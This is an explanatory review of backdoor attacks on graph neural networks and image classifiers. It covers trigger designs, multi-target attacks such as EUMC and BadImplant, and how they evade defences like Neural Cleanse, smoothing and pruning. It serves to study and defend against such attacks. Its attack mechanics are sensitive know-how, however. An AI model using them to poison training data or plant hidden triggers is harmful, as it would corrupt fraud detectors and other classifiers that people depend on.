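# Reverse-engineering backdoor triggers in graph neural networks, and why multi-target triggers escape detection

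## Background on graph neural networks and backdoor attacks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, meaning a set of objects and the links between them. It predicts a label for each object or one label for the whole graph. GNNs are used to detect fraud, find fake accounts on social networks, and predict whether a molecule is toxic. A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in such a model during training. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer the attacker chose in advance.

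Trigger reconstruction, also known as reverse engineering or trigger inversion, is one way to look for a backdoor in a trained model. The defender searches for a small pattern that pushes inputs into a given class, repeats the search for every class, and suspects any class that needs an unusually small pattern. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers. Graphs make the search harder, and attacks with several targets also make it harder to compare classes.

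### Graphs and message passing

A graph has $N$ nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Xu (2024) gives the usual notation in *Connecting the dots*, a doctoral thesis on backdoors in GNNs. An adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, with $A[u,v]=1$ if an edge joins $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. Each node also has a list of numbers called its features, and the lists for all nodes make up the feature matrix $X$. In a social network, the nodes are users, the edges are friendships, and the features might include a user's age.

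The nodes in a graph have no meaningful order, and each can have any number of neighbours. By contrast, each pixel in an image has a fixed position and the same arrangement of pixels around it. An attacker can therefore place a trigger in the bottom right corner of every image, but a graph has no equivalent fixed position.

GNNs use the edges through message passing. In each layer, every node collects the current feature vectors of its neighbours, combines them with its own, and puts the result through a learned transformation. For the graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used design, layer $k$ computes

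$$h_v^{(k)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( W^{(k)} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_v d_u}}\; h_u^{(k-1)} \Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ contains its raw features. $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $d_v$ is the number of $v$'s links, counting one from $v$ to itself. Training adjusts the weights in the matrix $W^{(k)}$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After $K$ layers, a node's vector reflects the features of only those nodes up to $K$ links away.

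The square root gives more weight to neighbours with few links, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose an account has three neighbours, so that $d_v=4$ counting itself. An attacker opens a new account and links it only to this one. The victim's count rises to 5 and the new account's is 2, so the new account's features enter the sum with weight $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32. The victim's own features get $1/5$, and those of an established neighbour with nine links get $1/\sqrt{50}$, about 0.14. In that layer, the new account's features, which the attacker chooses, have more weight than the victim's own.

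In node classification, the input is usually one large graph with labels on some of its nodes, and the model predicts the label of any other node from that node's final vector. In graph classification, the data are many separate graphs, each with its own label. The model pools all of a graph's node vectors into one vector, for instance by summing them, and classifies the graph from that vector. This pooling step is called the readout.

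The same records can often be used for either node classification or graph classification. For example, an analyst can treat a payment as one node in a network of payments, or extract the payment and those directly linked to it as a separate graph. An attack on node classification typically attaches a few trigger nodes to a victim node whose prediction the attacker wants to change. In an attack on graph classification, the attacker alters part of the graph being classified.

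### A backdoor in a fraud detector

In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested an attack on a dataset of 658 Bitcoin transactions, some illicit and some licit. Each transaction has a small graph, averaging about twelve nodes, that contains the transaction and the others that bitcoin flowed to or from. The training set has 438 of these graphs, half of them illicit.

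Suppose an attacker wants illicit payments to be classified as licit. From a training set of, say, 438 graphs, the attacker takes 22 illicit ones. In each, the attacker picks four nodes at random, replaces any links among them with a ring, and changes the graph's label to "licit". Someone else then trains a detector on all 438 graphs in the normal way. If such rings are very rare in clean graphs, the ring strongly predicts the label "licit", and the detector learns this pattern like any other. Later, the attacker arranges four transactions around an illicit payment in the same ring, and the detector classifies the payment as licit.

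The ring is the trigger and "licit" is the target class. The poisoning rate is the share of training graphs, or of training nodes, to which the attacker adds a trigger: here 22 in 438, or about 5 per cent. For an input $x$ with true label $y$, a trigger $\Delta$ and a target class $y_t$, Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write the attacker's two aims for the trained model $f$ as

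$$f(x+\Delta)=y_t, \qquad f(x)=y .$$

Attack success rate (ASR) measures the first aim. It is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Zhang and colleagues sensibly count only test graphs whose true label is something else, because classifying a licit graph as licit is not evidence that the trigger worked. Even a model without a backdoor rarely has an ASR of zero, because every model makes some mistakes and a few of them assign inputs to the target class.

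Clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, measures the second aim. If it dropped much, a user with a clean validation set would notice and might never deploy the model. In a typical node-level experiment, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, split the test graph in half, attach triggers in one half to measure the ASR, and leave the other unchanged to measure clean accuracy.

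On a second dataset, which contains genuine and fake Twitter users, Zhang and colleagues reached an ASR of 90 per cent while clean accuracy fell by 0.03. The trigger was large, at 30 per cent of the average graph, or about 19 of 63 nodes. Node-level attacks can work with much smaller triggers. Yang and colleagues use three-node triggers and poison ten victim nodes in Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers.

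None of this requires privileged access. If the training graphs come from users, malicious users can supply poisoned ones. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), which studies graphs that mix several kinds of node and link, assumes an attacker who activates the trigger using only what an ordinary user can do, such as opening accounts, editing profiles and making connections.

### Forms a trigger takes in a graph

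An attacker can change node features, links, or both, and *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classifies graph triggers by which of these they change. For a defender, it also matters whether the trigger stays the same from one victim to the next.

The 2021 attack on Bitcoin and Twitter data inserted the same random subgraph into every poisoned graph as the trigger. Its designers chose the subgraph's number of nodes and its density (the share of possible links that are present). They decided against a complete subgraph, in which every node is linked to every other, because a defender could search for one. Random subgraphs that look more like natural networks worked less well, because the more a trigger resembles the clean data, the harder it is for the model to associate it with a single label. Each node's only feature in those experiments was its number of links, so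 rewiring the nodes could also change their features.

*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) presents GTA, an attack that generates a different trigger for each victim graph. GTA trains a small neural network that reads part of the graph and outputs a subgraph, with its own links and features, to replace that part. Training alternates between improving this generator and adjusting the GNN so that it still performs well on clean graphs. The attacker publishes the GNN as a pre-trained model, and an unsuspecting user adds a classifier and fine-tunes it. The attack succeeded on over 91.4 per cent of triggered inputs in graph classification and over 69.1 per cent in node classification, with accuracy losses below 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points respectively. Xi and colleagues recognised that varying the trigger complicates detection, because inspecting a model for a backdoor amounts to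 searching for an abnormal shortcut into one class, and with GTA that shortcut may differ from graph to graph.

Other triggers change node features without changing links. In one node-level attack from Xu's thesis, the trigger is a set of values written into a few of the victim's features. *SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also puts the trigger entirely in node features. Some defences drop edges at random and look for nodes whose predictions change sharply, because cutting off a trigger subgraph should undo the attack. Pan, Chen and colleagues (*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, 2026) dropped the edges around SPEAR's victims and found that the predictions varied no more than those of clean nodes. Trigger reconstruction can also miss these attacks, since a search confined to added subgraphs cannot return a trigger made of altered feature values.

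### What the defender holds

Defences differ in what they need as input. Someone who collects the data and trains the model can use defences that inspect that data, but someone who downloads a finished model may not have it.

A defender with the least information has only the trained model, but can probe it with artificial inputs and check whether it assigns too many of them to one class. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, feed random vectors straight into the last part of an image classifier, where a backdoor tends to enlarge the region belonging to the target class. On a collection of more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean image models, their detector caught 99 per cent of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the clean ones. It identifies the target class but does not reconstruct the trigger. A defender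 with only the model can still reconstruct triggers by first generating substitute data. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a method for images that recovers substitute training examples from the model and then uses them to search for triggers.

A defender who has the model and a few clean samples can run standard trigger reconstruction, which searches for a pattern that sends the samples to the class under test when added to them. Neural Cleanse is the best-known method of this kind for images. For GNNs, *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents GCleaner, which recovers a trigger subgraph from a backdoored model and then trains the model to ignore it. With clean data amounting to 1 per cent of the dataset, GCleaner reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to about 10 per cent.

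Retraining on clean samples is a weak substitute for finding the trigger. In tests on protein graphs in *Fine-tuning is Not Fine*, fine-tuning with 20 per cent clean data still left an attack success rate (ASR) of between 23 and 63 per cent, depending on the type of GNN.

A defender who holds the poisoned training data can search it for nodes or graphs that look out of place, remove them or neutralise their effect, and train a sound model. Yang and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both assume that the defender has the poisoned graph but does not know the victims or the target class. For graph classification, *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) also assumes a set of clean graphs for validation. These methods do not require reconstructing the trigger, but they are useless to a defender who has only the model.

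Defences that inspect the training data can also fail when a third party did the training. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, point out that a client who sends data to a cloud provider cannot be sure the provider trained only on that data. The client's copy of the data may be clean even if the model has a backdoor. Of the established defences the paper reviews, those still usable for detection in that setting need only the model and a few correctly labelled samples, which is why trigger reconstruction matters despite its weaknesses.

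A white-box defender has the model's parameters, while a black-box defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Neural Cleanse needs the parameters because it finds trigger patterns by gradient descent. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a detector for image models that needs only queries, a few clean samples and some generic templates for what a trigger might look like.

### One target or several

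Most studies of GNN backdoors examine One-to-One attacks, in which one trigger leads to one target class. *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) introduced two other designs for graphs. In a One-to-N attack, one trigger can lead to N different target classes, depending on the value or intensity the attacker sets. In an N-to-One attack, N partial triggers lead to one target class only when all N are present.

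## How attacks with several targets or several triggers work

### Three ways to map triggers to classes

To write the One-to-N attack as a formula, let $\Delta(v)$ be the trigger with its adjustable setting, such as a particular node feature, at value $v$. The attacker pairs $N$ values with $N$ target classes and wants a model $f$ that satisfies

$$f(x+\Delta(v_i))=y_i \quad (i=1,\dots,N), \qquad f(x)=y .$$

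Even a simple model can follow such a rule. Suppose a node belongs to class A, and the trigger is a single feature whose value $v$ is normally 0. The model gives class A a score of 4, class B a score of $1+4v$ and class C a score of $8v-5$, and it predicts the class with the highest score. At $v=0$ it predicts A. At $v=1$ the scores are 4, 5 and 3, so it predicts B. At $v=2$ they are 4, 9 and 11, so it predicts C. The attacker selects the target by changing the value of this one feature.

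An N-to-One attack splits the trigger into parts $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_N$. The attacker wants

$$f(x+\Delta_1+\dots+\Delta_N)=y_t, \qquad f\Big(x+\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i\Big)=y \;\text{ for every } S\subsetneq\{1,\dots,N\}.$$

An input with only some of the trigger's parts keeps its true label. With four parts, there are 14 incomplete combinations, and the backdoor should stay inactive for all of them. A high ASR with every part present does not establish this, because a model with four ordinary backdoors into the same class, each activated by a single part, would score just as well. A tester also has to measure how often incomplete triggers change the prediction.

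An attacker can also plant several unrelated triggers in one model, each with its own target. Khan, Miah and Bi (2026), in *BadImplant*, define this for $m$ trigger subgraphs $T_1,\dots,T_m$ and target classes $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$:

$$f(x+T_i)=\tau_i \quad (i=1,\dots,m), \qquad f(x)=f_0(x).$$

Here $f_0$ is the model without a backdoor. On clean inputs, the backdoored model should reproduce that model's answers, including its mistakes.

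Researchers use "multi-target" both for One-to-N attacks and for attacks with separate triggers. *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* uses the term for one trigger at several values. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, by Yang and colleagues, uses it for simultaneous backdoors with different target labels, as do Khan and colleagues in a paper first posted in January 2026 as *Multi-Targeted Graph Backdoor Attack*. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor*, by Yang and colleagues, also lists N-to-One attacks under this heading, although they have only one target. A defence that works against "multi-target" attacks in one paper may therefore not have been tested against the kind in another.

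"Multi-trigger" can describe an N-to-One attack, which requires all the triggers to be present, or an attack like the one in *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022), where any one of M triggers is enough to activate a target class. A defender who finds one of those M triggers has exposed the target, whereas one part of an N-to-One trigger does nothing by itself.

### From images to node classification

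The names One-to-N and N-to-One come from *One-to-N & N-to-One* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022), a paper on image classifiers. For images, the adjustable setting is the intensity of the trigger pattern. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) puts triggers in separate channels of an image, such as its red, green and blue components. In one version, the channel that carries the trigger determines which backdoor activates. In the N-to-One version, every channel must carry a trigger. In experiments on the image collections CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a trigger in only one channel did not activate the N-to-One backdoor.

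The 2023 poster *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* applied both designs to node classification. The only result in its abstract is an ASR of up to 99.72 per cent, and the abstract does not give the datasets, values of N or poisoning rates. According to a later survey by Yang and colleagues, the One-to-N trigger consists of several feature dimensions, and different numbers in those dimensions lead to different targets. *Krait* (2024), which presents another graph backdoor attack, adds that the poster's attacks alter the features and labels of randomly sampled nodes, and that N was small, "such as 2 or 4". On the citation network Cora, which has seven classes, an attacker with four targets could not force misclassification into the other three classes.

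The 99.72 per cent figure is weak evidence about either attack. It is the best result from an unstated set of conditions, so it does not show the result for the least successful target. The abstract does not specify whether One-to-N or N-to-One produced it, and includes no figure for incomplete triggers.

The survey also describes MLGB (2024), a node-level attack with several triggers and several targets. MLGB encodes the target classes as vectors and trains a trigger generator together with the GNN, so the attacker must control how the model learns. The attacker in the 2023 poster only needs to alter training data.

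### Neighbouring backdoors

A year before the poster, *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2022) presented an attack that could target every class in a dataset without retraining the model. The attacker uses the weights of a trained GCN to design one trigger node for each target class. Connecting a trigger node to a victim node makes the model assign the victim to the corresponding class. Because the weights never change, clean accuracy stays exactly the same while the trigger nodes are unconnected.

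The attack exploits message passing. In a citation network, for example, a GCN associates certain words with papers in a particular field. A fake paper full of those words shifts the classification of any paper it cites toward that field. To choose the fake node's features, Chen and colleagues approximated the GCN by leaving out its ReLU steps. In that simplified model, the best features for a given target class do not depend on the victim, so the attacker can use the same node against the whole graph.

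The strongest version of the attack moved 96 to 100 per cent of Cora's test nodes into the chosen class, depending on the class, when it switched on 200 of the dataset's 1,433 features. With 50 features, it moved 68 to 97 per cent. On PubMed, a citation network with three classes, ten features were enough to move at least 98 per cent of test nodes, whichever class was chosen.

This attack is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because nobody planted anything during training, so there is no poisoning rate and no trace in the training data. It still complicates trigger reconstruction, because adding a single node can make these clean GCNs predict any class. A small trigger is therefore not enough to show that someone tampered with a GCN. The defender also has to know how small a trigger would be in a clean one.

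### EUMC

Adding targets can weaken an attack that changes the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Attack by Yourself* using UGBA, a 2023 node-level attack that trains a generator to produce inconspicuous triggers. They gave UGBA several generators for the different target classes and ran it on Flickr, a network of 89,250 nodes in seven classes. Its average ASR was 99.7 per cent with one target and 98.1 per cent with two, but fell to 65.5 per cent with three, 49.2 per cent with four and 24.7 per cent with seven.

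The last figure overstates how well the attack works. When all seven classes are targets, a trigger that does nothing still scores 14.3 per cent, because each node's ordinary prediction matches exactly one target. The results for three and four targets are close to the 67 and 50 per cent that would follow if two triggers worked and the rest failed, although the averages alone cannot confirm this.

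Li and colleagues designed the EUMC attack (NeurIPS 2025) to handle many targets. EUMC takes its triggers from the graph under attack. For each class, it keeps a pool of small subgraphs that push any node they join towards that class. It then adjusts these triggers against a stand-in model and matches each victim node with a trigger that has similar features. Any suitable trigger in a class's pool can activate that class, so EUMC resembles the M-to-N attack more than One-to-N.

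Real pieces of the graph also have realistic node features, which mattered most. Starting from random features instead cut the average attack success rate on Flickr from 89.4 to 61.5 per cent.

Li and colleagues tested EUMC on six datasets, with every class as a target, and averaged the results over three types of GNN. The ASR was 97.4 per cent on Cora, 90.4 per cent on Flickr and 83.8 per cent on OGB-arxiv, a citation network with 40 classes. Clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of a clean model's. The attack poisoned 100 of Cora's 2,708 nodes and 800 of OGB-arxiv's 169,343, or about 20 per target class in OGB-arxiv. The poisoned nodes made up only 3.7 and 0.5 per cent of these graphs, but a much larger share of the labelled examples that the model learns from, because most nodes in these experiments have no label.

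Li and colleagues attribute UGBA's decline to a general weakness of trained generators, which they consider too simple to manage many classes. Some of their own results don't fit this explanation well. GTA, the 2020 attack that also uses a trained generator, reached 93.1 per cent on Flickr with all seven targets, slightly more than EUMC. UGBA itself did much better with 40 targets on OGB-arxiv (63.7 per cent) than with seven on Flickr. Something about Flickr must contribute to the decline, and Li and colleagues mention its uneven classes.

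EUMC has a clearer advantage when someone defends the graph. After the defender removed the 10 per cent of edges joining the least similar nodes, GTA's ASR on Flickr fell to 15.0 per cent, barely above that of a trigger with no effect, while EUMC's was 90.3 per cent. A detector that filtered out unusual nodes also made little difference to EUMC, whose ASR was 89.6 per cent.

### BadImplant and interference between triggers

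BadImplant applies separate triggers to graph classification. Earlier attacks on this task replaced part of the graph. For example, Zhang and colleagues rewired some of its nodes. Khan and colleagues tried to plant three triggers at once by replacement and compared the results with their own method, BadImplant, which adds the trigger as new nodes and keeps the original edges. By default, a single edge joins the new subgraph to a random node.

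They used five datasets. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are collections of images that earlier researchers converted into graphs, with image patches as nodes. ENZYMES contains protein graphs, and the two Reddit datasets contain graphs of online discussions. All figures in the table are percentages, and each group of three ASRs has one for each trigger.

| Dataset | Accuracy of clean model | ASRs with replacement | Clean accuracy with replacement | ASRs with BadImplant | Clean accuracy with BadImplant |
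|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.6 | 2.5, 21.9, 78.1 | 18.1 | 99.8, 99.9, 99.9 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 99.3, 99.0, 99.5 | 51.7 | 100.0, 99.9, 99.9 | 51.8 |
| ENZYMES | 59.2 | 19.8, 14.0, 75.5 | 25.0 | 93.1, 89.0, 94.1 | 55.8 |
| Reddit-Multi-12k | 49.6 | 58.5, 87.0, 57.1 | 48.7 | 99.6, 98.8, 98.7 | 49.1 |
| Reddit-Multi-5k | 56.6 | 64.0, 82.3, 37.4 | 56.5 | 98.9, 99.3, 96.4 | 56.3 |

Khan and colleagues say replacement fails because it destroys links that the model needs to recognise a graph's true class, and because one dominant trigger can interfere with how the model learns the others. The MNIST results fit this account. The three ASRs add up to about 103 per cent, and the total would be around 100 per cent if the model ignored which trigger was present and gave every altered graph the same mix of answers. The model apparently learned to send most altered graphs to one target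 and barely learned to tell the triggers apart. Its accuracy on clean graphs also collapsed. On the Reddit datasets the totals are close to 200 per cent, so the model distinguished the triggers to some extent.

This explanation does not account for the results on CIFAR-10, where replacement worked almost as well as BadImplant. The comparison may also favour BadImplant, because Khan and colleagues used the same trigger sizes and densities for both methods and did not tune replacement separately. Their experiments show that three triggers can interfere badly under replacement, but not that this is unavoidable.

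The stated poisoning rate of 5 per cent means that, for each trigger, the attacker poisons 5 per cent of the graphs in every class other than the target. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size, that comes to 4.5 per cent of the training set per trigger, or 13.5 per cent for three. Khan and colleagues also planted ten triggers, one for every class, and reported a mean ASR of 99.87 per cent with a loss of about three points in clean accuracy. By the same calculation, that attack poisons 45 per cent of the training set, which would be hard to hide from anyone who checked a sample of the labels. An attack with three triggers at a rate of 1 per cent each is more worrying for a defender, because it poisons only 2.7 per cent of the training set and every ASR on CIFAR-10 was still above 99.7 per cent.

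The next table compares the graph attacks. The poster's ASR is a maximum. The ASRs for Chen and colleagues and for Khan and colleagues are ranges over individual targets and datasets. The range for Li and colleagues is of averages over all targets, so the ASR for one target could be much lower than the range suggests.

| Attack | Task | Kind of trigger | Number of targets | Poisoning rate | ASR |
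|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-target & Multi-trigger Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* | Node classification | Values of several node features | Small, such as 2 or 4, for One-to-N; 1 for N-to-One | Not stated in the abstract | Up to 99.72% |
| Chen and colleagues | Node classification | One added node per target | 3 to 9 | None; the model is unchanged | 94–100% with the largest number of features tested |
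| Li and colleagues (EUMC) | Node classification | Pool of subgraphs for each target | 3 to 40 | 0.15–3.7% of all nodes | 84–97% |
| Khan and colleagues (BadImplant) | Graph classification | One added subgraph per target | 3; up to 10 on CIFAR-10 | 5% of each non-target class per trigger; 13.5% overall on CIFAR-10 | 89–99.95% with three targets |

### BadImplant against smoothing and pruning

Khan and colleagues tested BadImplant against two general defences, neither of which tries to recover a trigger. Randomized smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one and takes a majority vote. If a backdoor depends on exact values, the noise should disrupt it in most copies. In this test, the defender made 100 copies of each graph and added random noise to the node features.

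The noise damaged the model's ordinary predictions more than it damaged the backdoor. On MNIST, average ASR stayed above 90 per cent even when clean accuracy fell from 90 to 60 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it was still around 80 per cent when the noise had halved clean accuracy. On the Reddit datasets, ASR remained at about 99 per cent, but clean accuracy hardly moved either, so the noise was probably too weak to be much of a test. These graphs have no features of their own, and the defender added noise to each node's number of links without changing the links themselves. Smoothing that removed nodes or links at random would test a trigger made of extra nodes more directly.

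Fine-pruning modifies the model instead of the input. The defender retrains it briefly on clean graphs and removes neurons that these graphs rarely activate, on the theory that a backdoor relies on neurons the model otherwise uses little. Khan and colleagues gave the defender between 5 and 10 per cent of each dataset as clean samples and removed progressively more neurons. On MNIST, average ASR was still above 90 per cent when clean accuracy had dropped below 40 per cent. On the other four datasets, it stayed above 80 per cent while clean accuracy fell substantially, by half on the Reddit graphs. Pruning would therefore make the model too inaccurate to use before it removed the backdoor. BadImplant's triggers seem to activate largely the same neurons that the model uses for clean graphs.

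## Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation and flagging the suspect class

Unlike smoothing and pruning, trigger reconstruction searches for the trigger itself. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) developed the version researchers still use as their main baseline. Nearly all the evidence about it comes from images.

### Why a backdoor acts as a shortcut

Suppose someone wants to make a clean traffic-sign classifier label every sign a stop sign by making the same change to every image. The change has to be large because it must overcome everything that distinguishes each of the other signs from a stop sign. If the classifier has a backdoor, adding a small sticker to each image may be enough.

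Let $d_y$ be the size of the smallest single change that sends inputs from all other classes into class $y$. If the attacker planted a trigger $\Delta$ with target class $y_t$, Wang and colleagues expect that

$$d_{y_t} \le |\Delta| \ll \min_{y \ne y_t} d_y .$$

The first inequality must hold if the trigger works on every input, because the planted trigger is itself one of the possible changes. The second is only expected to hold, since it depends on the attacker choosing a small trigger and on the other classes being hard to reach without a trigger unless the changes are large. Neural Cleanse estimates $d_y$ for every class and looks for one far below the rest.

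### Searching for the smallest trigger

For each class $y$, the defender searches for two things: a pattern $p$, which contains colours for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which determines where the pattern appears. Applying them to an image $x$ gives a new image $x'$. At pixel $(i,j)$ and colour channel $c$,

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,p_{i,j,c}.$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. Values in between blend the two, which lets gradient descent adjust the mask gradually. The same mask and pattern apply to every image in $X$, the defender's set of clean images. The defender solves

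$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} m_{i,j}.$$

The loss $\ell$ is high when the model gives class $y$ a low probability, so minimising the first term favours triggers that make the model predict $y$. The second term penalises a large mask. Without it, the search could cover each image with a complete picture of a stop sign.

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99 per cent of the clean images to class $y$. This also makes mask sizes comparable across classes, since a mask that rarely works could be very small for any class. The defender repeats the search for every class and records each mask's size, the sum of its values.

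### The anomaly index

To decide whether the smallest mask is suspiciously small, the defender compares it with the median size over all classes. If $s_y$ is the mask size for class $y$ and $M$ is the median, the anomaly index is

$$I_y = \frac{|s_y - M|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_{k}\,|s_k - M| .$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far a typical class lies from the median. For data that follow a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. An unusually large mask only means the class is hard to reach.

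In an invented example, a model has seven classes whose masks have sizes 20, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 115. The median size is 100, and the distances from it are 80, 10, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 15, which have a median of 10. The first class has an index of $80/(1.4826 \times 10) \approx 5.4$, so the defender flags it. No other class has an index much above 1. If the defender used the mean and standard deviation instead, the first class would score only about 2.4, because its small mask lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

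The index needs a reasonable number of classes. With only two, both sizes are equally far from the median, so both classes have an index of $1/1.4826$, or 0.67, however much the sizes differ. Neural Cleanse could therefore never use this index to flag a fraud detector that chooses between "licit" and "illicit". With three classes, the index can exaggerate small differences. For example, sizes of 90, 100 and 101 give the first class an index of 6.7.

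### Results with one target class

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, each with a single target class, along with clean versions. They planted four of the backdoors themselves by stamping a white square on the bottom right corner of some training images and changing their labels. The square covered about 1 per cent of the image, and the poisoning rate was 10 to 20 per cent. The other two models came from an earlier attack that uses a trigger designed to activate particular neurons strongly. Those triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7 per cent of the image.

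The target class had an anomaly index above 3 in all six backdoored models, and no class in the clean models reached 2. The last two columns of the table are percentages before and after Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed triggers to repair the models.

| Model | Classes | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 16 | 12 | 99.9 → 0.6 | 98.5 → 97.7 |
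| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 15 | 97.4 → 0.1 | 96.5 → 92.9 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 97.2 → 6.7 | 97.5 → 97.9 |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171 | 97.0 → 6.1 | 95.7 → 97.4 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 99.9 → 3.7 | 70.8 → 79.2 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 97.6 → 0.0 | 71.4 → 78.8 |

These are good results for an easy case. Six models is a small sample, and an attacker who can poison a tenth of the training data has a lot of control over it.

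The method also flagged 23 innocent classes in the YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square. The YouTube Face model has 1,283 classes, and if their mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 would fall that far below the median by chance. But the clean version of that model produced no false alarms, so planting the backdoor may have made other classes easier to reach as well.

Running a separate search for each class is slow. Searching all the classes in the YouTube Face model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and Wang and colleagues estimated up to 17 days for their more complicated models. They found that the ranking of classes stabilised early, so they stopped each search after about ten steps and finished it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks, plus 100 random ones to estimate the normal spread. The shortened search took 1.3 hours and still found the target.

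In the four models with white squares, the reconstructed trigger looked similar to the original and appeared in the same corner. In the other two, it was far smaller, looked different and appeared in a different place, but it still activated the backdoor, which is enough for detection. Hwang and Seok (2026, *What Response Marginals Miss*) therefore count any trigger whose attack success rate reaches a chosen threshold as a success, whether or not it matches the planted one.

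### Filtering inputs and repairing the model

Repair is more sensitive to differences between the reconstructed trigger and the original. Wang and colleagues tried three uses for the reconstructed trigger, all of which rely on it affecting the inside of the model in a similar way to the original.

An input filter can protect the model while it is in use. The defender adds the reconstructed trigger to clean images, finds the 1 per cent of neurons in the second-to-last layer that respond most strongly to it, and rejects any input that activates them above a set threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5 per cent of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2 per cent of triggered images in the four white-square models, but 4.3 and 28.5 per cent in the two models where the reconstructed trigger looked different from the original.

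The defender can instead remove those neurons. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30 per cent of the layer brought the ASR close to zero but lowered clean accuracy by five points. In Trojan Square, pruning the same share cut the reconstructed trigger's ASR to 10.1 per cent, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3 per cent of the time. A defender with only the reconstructed trigger to test would have thought the repair had mostly succeeded.

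Unlearning worked best and produced the results in the table. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the clean training data (or all of it for PubFig, which is small), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images and kept their correct labels. One pass of training on this set taught the model to ignore the trigger. Training on clean images alone left the ASR above 93 per cent in all four white-square models.

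Repairing a model against one trigger may leave it vulnerable to other patterns. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested image models after several defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance level, and found other patterns that still reached the target class more than 90 per cent of the time. They adjusted these patterns to each image, and a standard attack that needs no backdoor found comparable ones, so clean models may share some of the remaining weakness. Even so, a low ASR for one known trigger is poor evidence that a model is safe.

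### What Neural Cleanse assumes

Neural Cleanse can fail if any of four assumptions is wrong.

The outlier test assumes that most classes are clean, because otherwise the median no longer describes a clean class. Wang and colleagues state this assumption and argue that an attacker who wants to stay hidden would not plant many backdoors. They also tested models with several infected classes, which is directly relevant to One-to-N attacks.

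It also assumes that the trigger is small compared with the changes needed to move clean inputs into other classes. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square in the traffic-sign model, the index fell below the threshold once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or about 19 per cent of the image. The limit was 18 per cent for MNIST and 39 per cent for YouTube Face, where the many classes are harder to reach, so a larger trigger still stands out. A large trigger can also be inconspicuous. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a faint pattern spread over the whole image that both Neural Cleanse and DeBackdoor missed.

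The search looks for one trigger that works on almost every input, so it can miss a backdoor that affects only one source class. Wang and colleagues therefore searched each pair of source and target classes separately, which found such a backdoor on MNIST but multiplied the work by the number of classes. The search can also miss unreliable triggers. In *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), Neural Cleanse found the target class when the attack success rate was high but not when it was low. *DeBackdoor* reports that image models trained on triggers that vary between inputs often also learn a fixed trigger, which a search can find.

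Finally, gradient descent has to lead to the trigger, and it makes progress only if partly correct patterns already push inputs towards the target class. Hwang and Seok describe two attacks, GRASP and BELT, that make near copies of the trigger less effective while the exact trigger still works. A defender might then miss a small trigger.

Besides missing backdoors, the method can mistake a class that is naturally easy to reach for a target. DeBackdoor has the same problem, even though it ranks triggers by attack success rate (ASR) rather than size. On MNIST, every wrong target it identified was the digit 8, because other digits need little change to look like an 8.

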